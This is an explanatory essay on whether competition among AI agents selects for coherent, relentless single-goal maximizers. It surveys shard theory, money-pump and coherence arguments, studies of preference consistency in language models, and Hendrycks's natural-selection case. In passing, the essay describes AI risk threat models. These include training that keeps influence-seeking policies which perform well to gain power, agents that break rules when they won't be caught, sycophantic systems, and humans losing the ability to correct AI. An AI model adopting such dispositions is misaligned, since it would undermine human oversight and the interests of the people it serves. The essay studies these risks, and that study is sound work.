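# Does competition select for AI agents that maximize a single goal?

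## The argument and its terms

One argument in AI safety holds that competition will eventually favour AI agents that maximize a single goal, whatever mix of values their training gave them. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, such as writing software, buying supplies or negotiating prices with other agents. Companies run many agents side by side, pay for more copies of the ones that earn money, model new versions on them and switch off the rest. This is an example of selection, a change in how common different types are because some are copied, funded or kept more than others.

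The argument matters because of an older worry about advanced AI. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom imagined a machine with a single goal, such as making paperclips. They pointed out that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a determined machine would seek them. Many researchers now doubt that training produces such machines. If they are right, there is less reason to worry, unless competition selects for such machines anyway.

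### Contextual values and coherent maximizers

The best-known account of how training produces many values at once is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), proposed in 2022. CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), describes human values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that past rewards have shaped and particular contexts activate. In the summary's example, a friend's smile triggers the brain's reward centre, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. After enough smiles, the person has a friendship shard, which strongly influences their decisions when an invitation arrives but has little effect while they are doing a tax return.

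LawrenceC, a researcher outside the shard theory group, summarized the theory in nine theses in December 2022. According to this summary, most shards are about things in the agent's picture of the world, so a baby's juice shard is about juice and not just a sweet sensation. A shard influences the planning done by the rest of the mind but does no planning itself. For example, the juice shard might bring up a memory of juice, because doing so has led to juice before.

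The same could happen in a language model. Suppose its developer rewards it in programming sessions for code that passes tests, and in conversations for replies that human raters find considerate. Under shard theory, we would expect these rewards to produce two separate influences on its behavior. In a code editor, the model would work persistently to fix failing tests. When a user writes about a death in the family, that drive would be inactive, and a drive to be considerate would shape the reply. The model need not have any way of weighing passed tests against comforted users, because no task in its training required one.

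A coherent maximizer does have such an exchange rate. In every situation, it tries to reach the highest outcome it can on one consistent ranking. *Is strong coherence anti natural*, a forum post that doubts whether real minds work this way, describes the maximizer semi-formally as approximately picking the action with the highest expected value of one fixed utility function U, which gives every state of the world a number. The shard agent would instead score an action a in a context c roughly as w₁(c)·v₁(a) + w₂(c)·v₂(a) + …, where each v stands for a value and each weight w changes with the context. Such an agent can prefer outcome A to outcome B in the code editor and B to A in conversation, so no single U can represent its preferences.

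In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist described the maximizer as a kind of wrapper. A final goal directs all of the agent's abilities, such as inferring what people think or finding simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, and none of those abilities can change the goal. Nostalgebraist asked why anyone should assume that the goal is fixed in this way.

LawrenceC found no precise definition of a shard in shard theory, and no procedure for identifying one in a neural network. The selection argument doesn't depend on either, because it requires only a distinction between a coherent maximizer and a pluralistic agent, which keeps several values or rules without reducing them to a single quantity.

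### The four premises

In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. AI agents differ in how coherently and how relentlessly they pursue goals.
2. The more coherent and relentless agents gain more resources.
3. Those resources become copies, successors or influence that inherit the trait.
4. This selection is strong and lasting compared with human choice and with chance.

Therefore coherent and relentless agents come to dominate.

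"Relentless" here means pursuing a goal without ever being satisfied and without side constraints. Side constraints are rules, such as "never lie to a supplier", that hold however much breaking them would help. The argument has the same form as Darwin's: types vary, differ in fitness (the rate at which a type increases its numbers or resources in a given environment), and pass on their traits. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) argues that AI systems increasingly meet these conditions.

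Agents seem to differ in coherence, but the difference is hard to measure. A participant in the discussion under *Is strong coherence anti natural* cited a survey in which experts rated various entities for intelligence and for coherence. The more intelligent an entity was, the less coherent the experts thought it. They rated a single ant as among the most coherent and a human as among the least. Another participant replied that the meaning of "coherence" was shifting. The survey's write-up listed several possible measures: for animals, spending all resources on survival; for organizations, spending them all on the stated mission; for machine-learning systems, robustness to changes in the environment. Humans score very badly on the measure for animals and would probably score highest on the one for machines. The survey's respondents did not use these measures, but the objection is a good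 one. An ant that would stop feeding its queen if someone moved it to a new place has a simple routine rather than a consistent goal.

*Agency and Coherence* uses a thought experiment to support the claim that coherence is an advantage. It starts with a population of replicators whose random reflexes each turn one situation into another. Some replicators turn A into B, B into C and C back into A, so they end up where they started. Others never return to an earlier situation, so they reach useful situations more often and leave more descendants. Once these coherent replicators are common, the rest do even worse, because a coherent agent can seek out an incoherent one and take its resources through a series of trades (a "money pump"), whereas a mindless environment would exploit incoherence this way only by accident.

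Coherence may also slow an agent down. A comment under that post compares an agent that takes one unit of time per step and always acts coherently with a rival that takes 0.99 units but acts incoherently on one step in a hundred. If a single incoherent step loses the race, the faster agent still wins more often than not on tasks of up to 68 steps, because 0.99 to the power of 68 is just over one half. The commenter added that this calculation no longer applies once coherent agents can exploit incoherent ones. The premise therefore depends on how long the tasks are and which other agents are present. The thought experiment also doesn't address relentlessness, since a replicator that never doubles back could still stop when it has enough.

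The premise about inheritance has two requirements. First, a win must increase the winner's power in the next round, a kind of contest the philosopher Joe Carlsmith singled out in a July 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition. Winning a card game of pure luck gives no advantage in the next game, so such games select for nothing. Second, the winnings must go to the winner's own lineage, meaning the copies or successors that share its inherited traits. A firm that makes a fortune with a single-minded trading agent may run ten thousand more copies of it. But it may instead pay a dividend or buy a different developer's model next year, in which case the money doesn't help the trait spread.

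Most of the disagreement is about how strongly competition selects for single-goal agents. People choose which systems to build and keep, and they may dislike the trait that wins contests. Even strong selection may favour a mixture of behaviours over the pursuit of a single goal. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* extends an existing evolutionary model of choice under risk to interacting populations of humans and AI systems. It finds conditions in which a mixture of behaviour that benefits humans and behaviour that serves the AI lineage itself grows faster in the long run than either alone.

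### Consistent, relentless, or keen to spread

People who expect maximizers to win often treat three predictions as one: that the winners will be consistent, that they will be relentless, and that they will value their own spread. Each can be true while the other two are false.

An agent that buys stock for a chain of shops might rank outcomes by how full the shelves are, up to 95 per cent, and be indifferent to anything beyond that. It never undoes its own purchases, and it stops buying at 95 per cent, so it is consistent but not relentless. A second agent might push suppliers for better terms without limit when it is buying, and return as much as it can for refunds when it is handling returns, including goods it bought that morning. It is relentless in each role but inconsistent across them. A third might have the usual mix of values that vary with context, plus a mild preference for its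 own adoption. It recommends itself when a manager asks which software a new branch should install, but does nothing else to get itself adopted.

The gap between consistency and relentlessness also weakens older arguments about AI and power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that certain things, including power, would make many different goals more likely to be achieved from the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would actually pursue those things. The second claim is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and are not always willing to pursue one at the expense of all the others. A person who would like more money may still refuse to move away from a sick parent to get it. The selection argument can be read as an attempt to close this gap. On this reading, many agents would hold back, but they will lose ground to the ones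 that do not. The premises about resources and strength have to support that prediction.

An agent can be consistent and relentless without valuing its own spread as an end in itself. A paperclip maximizer, for example, wants copies of itself only as a means to more paperclips. Carlsmith contrasts it with "locust-like" values, which aim at growth and at consuming resources as fast as possible, with no further use for them in mind. A locust that reached a new galaxy would burn all of it to reach the next one slightly sooner, which a paperclip maximizer would not do because it wants the galaxy for paperclips.

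Natural selection produced creatures that care about their own survival and that of their offspring. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accepts this but argues that the same doesn't apply to AI, because people select AI systems for satisfying their users. The paper therefore expects AI systems to be sycophantic, meaning slavishly eager to please. This is a good reply to the prediction that AI systems will come to value their own spread, since a system that people keep because it pleases them can spread very widely without caring whether it does. The paper also concludes that nothing in the way people select or train AI would induce a desire for power. This doesn't follow, because an agent that wants only to please its users could still find power useful for doing so. The reply also depends on users continuing to do the selecting.

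### Training, self-reform and competition

Pressure towards a single goal could act on an agent at three stages. The selection argument concerns only the last, after training, when agents compete with each other for money, copies and influence.

Training comes before that, when an algorithm repeatedly adjusts one network to strengthen whatever produced rewarded behaviour. LawrenceC thinks this pushes towards agents that pursue reward directly, because fewer stand-ins for reward match it on every task as the range of tasks grows. A commenter on the same post objected that training can only strengthen what an agent has actually done. If a glitch in the video game StarCraft gave a million points for one exact sequence of 300 actions, a program learning the game would practically never stumble on that sequence, so training would never select for using it. *Agency and Coherence* adds that most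 models learn alone, with no rivals trying to exploit their inconsistencies, and so face weaker pressure towards coherence than they would among competitors.

An agent might also make itself more coherent. LawrenceC lists as one of shard theory's claims that the shards that plan ahead will end up controlling the agent. For example, a "be healthy" shard steers a person down a street without a candy store, so the candy shard is never activated or reinforced, and it fades. LawrenceC is unsure about the mechanism and thinks shards might merge and reconcile instead of displacing one another, but agrees that the agent should become more coherent over time.

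A bolder version of this view treats shards as a middle stage between a bundle of reflexes and a unified maximizer. Minds move past this stage through self-knowledge. For example, someone might feel uneasy about debt only when a bill arrives. Once she notices the pattern and concludes that she dislikes debt, she can turn down a loan whose first bill is years away, even though she feels no unease when deciding. She now plans around the goal of avoiding debt. An agent that did this with all its shards would have a list of explicit goals, would notice where they conflict, and would have reason to resolve the conflicts with one overall ranking. On this view, today's systems have barely begun to reflect on themselves, so they are weak evidence about mature ones.

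*Is strong coherence anti natural* denies that minds tend to become maximizers of a single goal. All the capable minds we know of came from search-like processes such as evolution or gradient descent (the standard method of training neural networks). The post argues that these processes produce malleable, contextual values rather than fixed final goals, and that a mind with such values would not choose to replace them. Most people, for example, would refuse a pill that turned them into maximizers of one fixed function, because it would destroy most of what they now care about.

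One commenter on the post asked about smaller pills, arguing that parts of a mind get more done when they work together than when they get in each other's way, so a little coherence should tend to grow. The post's author answered that shards carry different weights in different contexts, so even cooperating shards do not add up to one fixed function. The author also refused any pill for coherence as such, but would happily take one to dull a particular urge that kept interfering with more important values. An agent that makes many such repairs becomes more coherent without deciding to. The pill argument therefore works against a sudden swap to one simple goal, but much less well against a long run of small fixes. Still, an agent that only removes conflicts among its values can keep all of them, along with its sense of when it has enough, so this kind of reflection makes it more consistent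 without making it relentless.

Another reply to *Is strong coherence anti natural* granted that it may be a terrible idea for agents with malleable values to become strong maximizers, or to build them, but pointed out that it could happen anyway. In a disorganized society, competition can produce an outcome that every participant would have rejected. What a pluralistic agent would choose then matters less than how it fares against competitors, which depends first on whether incoherence leaves an agent worse off. The "coherence arguments" are meant to show that it does. Grace (2021) defends them against critics in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* as a reason to expect advanced AI to become goal-directed, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

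## Coherence as a competitive advantage

The simplest coherence argument is the money pump. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates it with fruit. Suppose an agent has circular preferences, preferring an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. It has an apple and $10, and it will pay 10 cents to swap its fruit for one it prefers. A dealer gives it a quince for the apple and 10 cents, then a pear for the quince and 10 cents, then the original apple for the pear and 10 cents. The agent now has the same apple and $9.70, and after 33 such rounds it has the apple and 10 cents.

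A coherent maximizer would refuse at least one of these swaps, because no ranking can put every fruit in the cycle above the next. So coherence has an advantage in principle, though the size of that advantage depends on who else is trading.

### When a money pump costs anything

The example shows that the agent could lose money, but competition selects against the agent only if it actually loses money. For that to happen, a rival has to find the cycle and keep offering the trades, and the agent has to keep accepting them.

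How much an incoherent agent loses depends heavily on how often it repeats its losing trades. Suppose an agent has a $10,000 account that earns 5 per cent a month. If it completes one lap of trades a day and loses 30 cents each time, it loses about $9 a month, or 0.09 per cent of the account. It would still finish ahead of a coherent rival that earned 4.9 per cent, and luck could easily outweigh a loss this small and keep selection from acting on it. If a dealer's program runs the agent through a lap every second, the account is empty in a little over nine hours.

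Economists use the money pump index to measure how much a dealer could extract from a shopper whose choices are inconsistent. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives an example in which a shopper buys one basket of goods for 11 when a second basket would have cost 8. Later, at new prices, the shopper buys the second basket for 9 when the first would have cost 7. A dealer who bought the rejected basket each time and sold the shopper the chosen one would have spent 15 and taken in 20, a profit equal to a quarter of the shopper's spending. The index measures this potential profit, whether or not such a dealer exists.

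The agent might also learn to repair itself. AI Impacts lists four conditions for this: the agent must be able to detect the problem, the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the repair a priority, the possible loss must motivate it to become coherent, and it must be able to change its own preferences. Many AI agents couldn't change their own preferences, but their owners can step in. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that when a language model's choices cycle, the person or firm it acts for loses money to a counterparty. That firm could retrain the model or add a simple check that blocks it from paying to get back something it sold an hour ago. With the check, the agent would still have circular preferences, but they would no longer cost the firm money, so the competitive pressure to remove them would end.

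Some incoherence wastes resources even when nobody exploits it. An agent that buys goods in the morning and returns them in the afternoon pays for shipping both ways. Grace gives the example of a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities, so it tries to expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its core business the next. Such a company gets less done than a competitor that follows either plan. This kind of waste is probably a better basis for the selection argument than the money pump, because it doesn't require an adversary.

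### Three ways coherence arguments could affect AI

Grace describes three ways these arguments could change what AI systems are like: through agents reforming themselves, through the design and training that produce agents, and through competition.

Her example of a badly behaved assistant can illustrate all three. The assistant agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at the start, and can't attend the morning classes. The assistant might notice this and weigh money against gym access more consistently in future. Its developer might catch the mistake in testing. Or perhaps nobody notices, but users of a rival assistant that avoids the mistake save $52 a year, and over time more people choose the rival.

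Competition is a slower and less certain route to coherence than it looks. It favors a coherent assistant only if users compare assistants by total cost, and saving a dollar a week may matter less to them than a pleasant manner. The assistant's own lineage also has to benefit, for example through more subscriptions. Grace works out the argument for self-reform and expects the other two arguments to be similar, but says she hasn't thought them through.

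Grace is also cautious about how strong these pressures are. After hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, a pair of questions about gambles that many people answer in a way no expected-utility maximizer would. She notes that this is weak evidence about AI, because how hard inconsistencies are to fix depends on the tools available, and engineers can change software much faster than evolution changes brains.

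### Does coherence rule anything out?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behavior maximizes some utility function. Even a creature that just twitches on the ground perfectly maximizes a function that gives 1 if it makes exactly the twitch it does make in each situation, and 0 otherwise. Similarly, a passenger who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't been money-pumped, because the passenger wanted a few days in Paris. If coherence is compatible with any behavior, then we can't infer from an advanced AI's coherence whether it will pursue goals in any worrying sense.

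Grace has two replies. First, coherence can make some behavior much more likely without making any behavior impossible. An assistant that starts out caring about money and gym access will probably end up with a more consistent version of those concerns, and is very unlikely to end up wanting one particular sequence of twitches. Second, agents that behave the same way can differ internally, and the difference can affect what they do next. She compares two parked cars, one with a couple who are happy to sit there and one with a couple who are stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from the street, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

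Both replies work well for an agent that can examine and change itself. But competition between agents depends on what happens to an agent's resources and hardly at all on what the agent wanted. An incoherent assistant that overpays because its preferences conflict loses the same dollar a week as a coherent assistant that overpays because it enjoys overpaying, so the two are equally easy to beat.

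So competition selects against waste. Grace similarly says in passing that competitive pressure probably pushes a system to consistently value the resources it needs to survive, even if the system has nothing we would call preferences. This claim is narrower than the selection argument's original one, but much easier to defend. It also leaves a lot of room for agents that don't maximize a single goal. A shopping agent could be scrupulously consistent about money while using several values that it never adds up to judge which present would suit a grieving friend.

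### Agents that decline to rank some options

For years, writers on AI safety cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT), reviews the cited theorems and finds that none of them states this. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, states that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, with no reference to dominated strategies or exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes two of the four axioms.

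One of those two is completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. In EJT's example, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference, it has a "preferential gap", which no utility function can represent.

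A gap does seem to expose the agent to a money pump. The agent could swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it prefers neither side in either trade. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it turned down earlier, which blocks the second swap. The rule also never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences aren't circular, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later trades to earlier ones. The rule doesn't help the fruit trader, whose strict preferences are circular.

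The rule has a practical drawback in a competitive setting because it requires memory. An AI agent that forgets everything between sessions could give up the egg on Monday and accept the egg minus a dollar on Tuesday. A thousand copies working for one firm would have to share a record of every option any of them had turned down. An agent with complete preferences would not need this record, which gives it an advantage, though a shared database would remove most of it.

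Wentworth (2019) had earlier defended incomplete preferences in a different way. *Why Subagents?* describes a committee that chooses pizza toppings and changes its order only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever it has. No series of trades can leave it worse off, because each trade has to leave every member at least as well off. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. Financial markets are a real example. They are extremely hard to exploit, but in general they have no utility function, because the trades a market will accept depend on how wealth is spread among the traders. Wentworth added that selection pressure usually neither favors nor penalizes preferences that depend on history in this way.

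This looks like good news for agents whose values depend on context, but only if each value can veto a choice. An agent is much easier to exploit if different values take control in different contexts. If it will pay to swap A for B when it is coding and pay to swap B for A when it is chatting, anyone who can move it between the two settings can keep collecting those payments, which makes the agent a money pump.

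Four years later Wentworth had changed position. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argued that a committee with vetoes avoids sure losses but misses gains that it could have had. Their example gives two members, David and John, these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

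John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and the first offer is anchovy, John vetoes the trade, and if they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni, David vetoes it. Suppose each gives up that veto in advance. When they trade mushroom for anchovy, David gains 2 and John loses 1. When they trade anchovy for pepperoni, John gains 2 and David loses 1. If the two trades happen equally often, each member gains 1 overall, and the committee now behaves as if it had a single ranking. If one trade is more common, they can use a lottery to decide whether each veto lapses, with the odds set so that they have anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

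Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument and list several gaps in it. One is that David and John have to agree about which offers are likely. Another is that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This is odd, although it would make sense if a designer or an evolutionary process had set their preferences beforehand.

An agent could also get the same gain without a contract. Wentworth and Lorell assume that an agent with no preference between two options keeps the one it has. An agent that followed Thornley's rule could instead trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, since it never ends up with something worse than what it gave up. It could do this without ranking anchovy against the other two. It might also decline the trades, because the rule permits them but doesn't require them.

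Missed gains matter in competition, as well as sure losses, because an agent that nobody can exploit still falls behind a rival that takes the gains it misses. This puts some pressure on vetoing committees to strike deals. But the committee's new ranking after the deal is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese, which reflects both members' tastes. A mind that became coherent this way would maximize a compromise among all its old values, without becoming relentless.

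### Coherence and capability in language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models are more coherent. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then picked sets of three outcomes at random and checked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. A single utility function also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

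Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave models science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, generally at least 30 times each, and split the errors into bias, which is the same every time (such as always picking the same wrong answer), and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence", which they define as variance divided by total error, rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family of models, it fell with model size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer step by step, and the larger ones reduced their bias much faster than their variance.

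Mazeika and colleagues looked at whether a model's stated preferences fit together, while Hägele and colleagues looked at whether its mistakes repeat. A model could have consistent preferences and still make different mistakes each time it attempts a task.

The second measure is also a ratio, which makes it a poor guide to competitive success. Suppose a small model has a total error of 10, of which 8 is bias and 2 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 20 per cent. A larger model has a total error of 2, of which 0.5 is bias and 1.5 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 75 per cent. Customers would still choose the larger model, because it makes far fewer mistakes and even its variance is slightly lower. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have less error and more error-incoherence at once.

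A forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), criticized the paper for switching between this technical definition and the ordinary meaning of the word. One commenter added that the industry is eager to improve on a measure from the evaluation group METR, which the commenter described as a test of staying coherent over longer periods. The criticism of the definition is fair, but one of the paper's points matters for competition. Variance tends to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. Averaging many attempts at a question reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts, but an agent that has already sent a payment can't go back and average over other attempts. A firm that finds good ways to catch such errors should do better, whatever its agents' values are.

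Later studies mostly support Mazeika and colleagues on cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and again found fewer cycles in more capable models. More capable models were also more averse to tedium. They were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when the work was dull, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. Coherence and usefulness can therefore grow together in general while a particular preference, such as avoiding long, dull tasks, becomes both more consistent and more of a problem for employers.

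In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A model that prefers one outcome to another should also prefer an improved version of the first. They compared each version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and measured the share of cases in which the model's support never fell as the versions improved. The average was 59.5 per cent. Larger models did not reliably score higher. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 25.3 per cent, the middle one 54.1 and the largest 41.3. Letting them reason first raised the scores to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6.

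In this test, one changed answer out of twenty can cause a dip and fail a whole series, even though a dealer would earn very little from such a slip. But a model that ignores the improvements completely will pass, because flat support never dips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent with reasoning, and also had notably flat support across the seven versions. The results are good evidence that a low rate of cycles doesn't guarantee consistent values, but weaker evidence of how much money anyone could extract.

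The remaining inconsistencies could be noise or signs of several values. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open models and concluded that no single ranking with random noise could explain the cycles in their choices. In one dilemma about a runaway car, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings, which the researchers call a "parliament of thoughts", often predicted the choices better. This sounds a lot like a pluralistic agent. However, some models also needed several rankings for questions about which city has more people, where the cause is surely confusion rather than conflicting values. *Do large language models rank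 moral values?* (2026) reports little evidence that models draw on several rankings of moral principles. No model was consistent in all 12 sets of questions, but where choices were consistent, a single ranking usually explained them.

The weakness a competitor could most easily exploit may be an agent's sensitivity to the menu of options, rather than cycles in its preferences. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments described by expected return and risk. The models' rankings had almost no cycles, but moving an option to a different place in the menu could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly it preferred one of the original two to the other. These effects change the choice only when the options are close in value. A seller who writes the menu could exploit this by putting the more profitable of two similar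 products in the favoured position.

Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model (trained it further) to have a particular attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched that target. This is an example of Grace's second route, in which makers install a consistent preference directly. If developers get good at this, most agents may be coherent about money before they compete, which would leave little variation in coherence for competition to select from.

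## Natural selection among AI systems

Competition can favor a trait only if some agents have it and others lack it. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin made this the first of three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more successors than others, and successors resemble the individuals they came from. The conditions don't mention genes, so they can apply to languages, firms or software as well as to animals. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued about how well AI systems meet these conditions and which traits would spread if they do.

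### What AI systems pass on

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that AI systems will easily meet all three conditions. He counts as heredity any process that makes new agents resemble older ones, including copying, modifying, imitating and reusing a successful dataset. Heredity in this broad sense is enough for some selection to occur, but how much new agents inherit depends on what people copy.

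A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and its prompt is the text that contains its instructions for a job. A developer can fine-tune the weights to make a modified descendant, or "distill" the model by training a new network to imitate its outputs.

| | Heredity | Source of variation | What counts as spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact copy | New training runs | More copies running, or the same ones running longer |
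| Prompt | Exact text, though a new model may respond to it differently | People or programs rewriting it | More agents using it |
| Fine-tuned descendant | Parent's weights, slightly changed | Further training for a particular task | More firms using it or tuning it again |
| Distilled model | Imitated behavior, without the weights | Choice of examples and of the new network | More firms using it in place of other models |

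An exact copy of a prompt can produce different behavior in a different model. If a prompt tells an agent never to accept a supplier's first offer, one model might make a single counteroffer, while its replacement might haggle for hours. The selection argument holds only if the behavior is passed on along with the text.

Agents can also pass on what they learn while running. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, describe Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one long run. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls the inheritance of learned improvements Lamarckian evolution, as distinct from Darwinian selection among existing variants. If an agent learns that breaking promises benefits it and saves this lesson in a memory that its successors read, the habit can spread without first arising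 by chance in some variant.

Hendrycks's appendix adds the stricter condition that the trait must itself cause some of the success. Suppose a phone maker installs one assistant on every handset, and that assistant happens to be relentless. The assistant would become far more common, but this would not be selection for relentlessness, because a less relentless assistant with the same contract would have spread just as far.

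### How quickly a small advantage spreads

The standard description of selection is the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is type i's share of the population, fᵢ is its fitness, and f̄ is the population's average fitness. A type's share grows when its fitness is above average, and the growth slows as the type becomes common, because the average then gets closer to the type's own fitness.

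If a population has two types and non-overlapping generations, and one type grows 5 per cent faster than the other, the ratio of the faster type to the slower one rises by a factor of 1.05 each generation. For the faster type to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, this ratio has to rise from 1 to 99 to 99 to 1, which is a factor of 9,801. This takes ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.05 ≈ 188 generations. After the first 50, the faster type still makes up only about 10 per cent of the population.

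How long this takes depends on what counts as a generation. A program that tests and rewrites prompts every hour would finish in eight days. Developers who released a new model every six months would need 94 years, and the market would surely change many times before then.

The calculation also assumes that maximizers keep the same advantage as they spread. Relentless hagglers, for example, might do well when most of their counterparts give in, but badly when they mostly meet each other and deals collapse. If their advantage fell steadily from 5 per cent when they were rare to minus 5 per cent when every agent was a relentless haggler, their share would settle at half. Maximizers would come to dominate only if they still had an advantage when they were common.

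### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

Before Hendrycks, the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned about influence-seeking patterns in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano pointed out that machine learning tries huge numbers of policies and keeps those that perform well. A policy that sought influence would have a reason to perform well, since performing well is a good way to gain influence, so training might keep it along with policies that actually share the developers' goals. Christiano compared this to the way economies and ecosystems can produce "greedy" patterns that expand at the expense of everything else.

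Hendrycks extended this kind of worry from training to the whole population of AI systems. He argues that natural selection will act on AI agents because they meet Lewontin's conditions. Companies adapt agents to different tasks, build new agents from old ones, and use some much more than others. The intensity of selection is uncertain, but he expects it to be high if there are many varied agents that adapt quickly and if firms and states compete hard.

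He then argues that natural selection usually produces selfish behavior, and that the exceptions won't protect us. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, but an AI far more capable than any human would gain little from sharing with us. Animals also make sacrifices for relatives, but AI systems would be much more closely related to each other than to humans. Firms that let AI make decisions without human approval would outcompete firms that don't, so people would gradually lose the ability to correct the result.

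Hendrycks uses "selfish" unusually broadly, to mean behavior that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. An AI that does a clerk's job well and puts the clerk out of work is selfish in this sense. The conclusion that successful AI systems will be selfish is therefore easier to establish than it sounds, and it is little evidence about whether they will have one goal or many.

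Hendrycks comes closer to the selection argument when he discusses side constraints. He compares agents told "never break the law" with agents told something like "don't get caught breaking the law". The second kind might behave legally almost all the time, but it can commit a profitable crime that would go unnoticed, which the first kind can't. This is an argument for one half of relentlessness, the absence of side constraints. It works best when customers and regulators can't tell the two kinds apart, because otherwise they could reward the first kind for its restraint.

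Hendrycks comes closest to discussing coherence in a short passage on "fitness convergence". If AI systems can edit their own values, some might choose to value fitness directly, and he expects these fitness maximizers to outcompete any system that values something else. They would be coherent, relentless and keen to spread. However, he gives no mechanism for this and only asserts that valuing anything except fitness is self-destructive, even though a paperclip maximizer would also make many copies of itself.

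Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks argues that a paperclip maximizer, the single-minded optimizer of older AI risk scenarios, would do badly among rivals without its senseless obsession. He also thinks that taking an aim such as personal power to an extreme can reduce fitness. An agent that hoards everything may do worse than one that gives resources to varied offspring who help each other. The paper therefore supports the prediction that competition weakens side constraints much more than the prediction that it produces a single goal, and the only goal the paper singles out is fitness.

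### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that the systems will therefore be selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from mating, and many breeds are now meek and obedient as a result. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners.

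Boudry and Friederich also point out that selection can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest biological cases, offspring inherit from one or two parents with small random changes, whereas AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competitors. But they think the most important difference is who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which members reproduce, and feral if it has escaped that control. On this criterion AI is domesticated, because GPT-5 didn't emerge from competition in the wild among slightly varied copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

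Biologists disagree about what counts as domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control. AI systems might likewise adapt to an environment that people created, even if nobody chose the traits that do well in it. For example, an assistant could spread through an office because colleagues copy each other's settings, even if no manager compared it with an alternative.

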